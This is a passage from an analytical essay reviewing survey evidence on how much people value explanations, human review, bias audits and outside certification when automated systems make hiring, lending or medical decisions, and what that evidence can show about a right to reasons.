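| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
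| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor tests for bias | 6.8 points |

The audit increased a system's appeal about half as much as an explanation did. People in Denmark and Singapore also gave testing for discrimination a little over half the weight they gave explanation.

These averages don't directly show whether an audit makes people care less about explanations, but they make it unlikely that an audit replaces explanations completely. If explanations added nothing when there was an audit, they would have to add about 26 points without one to average 13. For the audit's average to be only 7, adding an audit to a system that already gave explanations would then have to make people about 6 points less likely to choose it, which is hard to believe. An audit might still replace part of an explanation's value, and Wang and colleagues' public data could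 help establish whether it does.

Job seekers valued a right to human review slightly more than an explanation, so it seems a better substitute. But the survey included no details on how well the review worked, how long it took or whether the reviewer simply deferred to the AI. Applicants who don't know why they were rejected also can't tell the reviewer what to check.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether people want these protections only to correct mistakes. If so, an appeal should be worth much more when a system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejects 10%. Its value hardly changed (the 90% confidence interval for the change ran from −2.0 to +2.2 points), and neither did the value of an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues had similarly found that people rated explanations only slightly less important for a system that was right 90% of the time than for one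 that was right 60% of the time.

These results suggest that many people want reasons and appeals partly for their own sake, which fits the view that people are entitled to reasons for decisions about them. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge other explanations. People may doubt that appeals work in a company that makes so many mistakes, or may take an offer of appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. People comparing two lists of features may also just count the attractive ones without thinking about how they would work together.

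People value outside checks as well as good performance. In Bracic and colleagues' survey, FDA approval and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group, each made a visit 11 points more attractive. Explanation wasn't one of the options, so the survey can't show whether people would accept approval in place of an explanation. In citizens' juries run by the RSA, a British charity, people worried about unexplained hiring decisions and wanted an external auditing body to set and enforce guidelines for employers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents, in which 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

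### Choosing before a refusal

People in these studies said what they wanted before they knew whether a decision would go their way, and researchers can't assume they would say the same after a refusal. The juror who compared a transplant to the lottery was imagining a patient who gets a kidney, but a patient who keeps being passed over has more reason to ask how the system chose.

People who have been refused by an automated system might well want different things from people who haven't. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that fair procedure matters most to people who get a bad result. About 75% of the job seekers in their own study said that AI had evaluated them before, and this group didn't differ significantly from the rest in how much they wanted a human involved. But those who had been evaluated hadn't necessarily been rejected. A better study would recruit people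 whom a lender had recently refused, offer them a choice between the main reasons for the decision, a human review and an audit report, and then give them what they chose. The researchers could compare their choices with those of people still waiting for a decision.

Putting up with a system is also poor evidence of accepting it. On a five-point scale, the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study gave an average of 2.85 when asked whether employers had the right to decide this way, but 3.24 when asked whether they would apply to such employers. Someone who needs a job may apply whatever she thinks of the system. An employer that receives many applications therefore can't infer that the applicants have agreed to do without reasons.

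Even a perfect survey couldn't settle what a lender owes the people it refuses. It could help show that an interest in reasons is widespread, which is one part of Vredenburgh's test for a right, but the rest of the test requires argument. If 90% of borrowers would give up explanations for slightly more accurate lending, the other 10% could still object that the majority had no right to give up the minority's explanations too.
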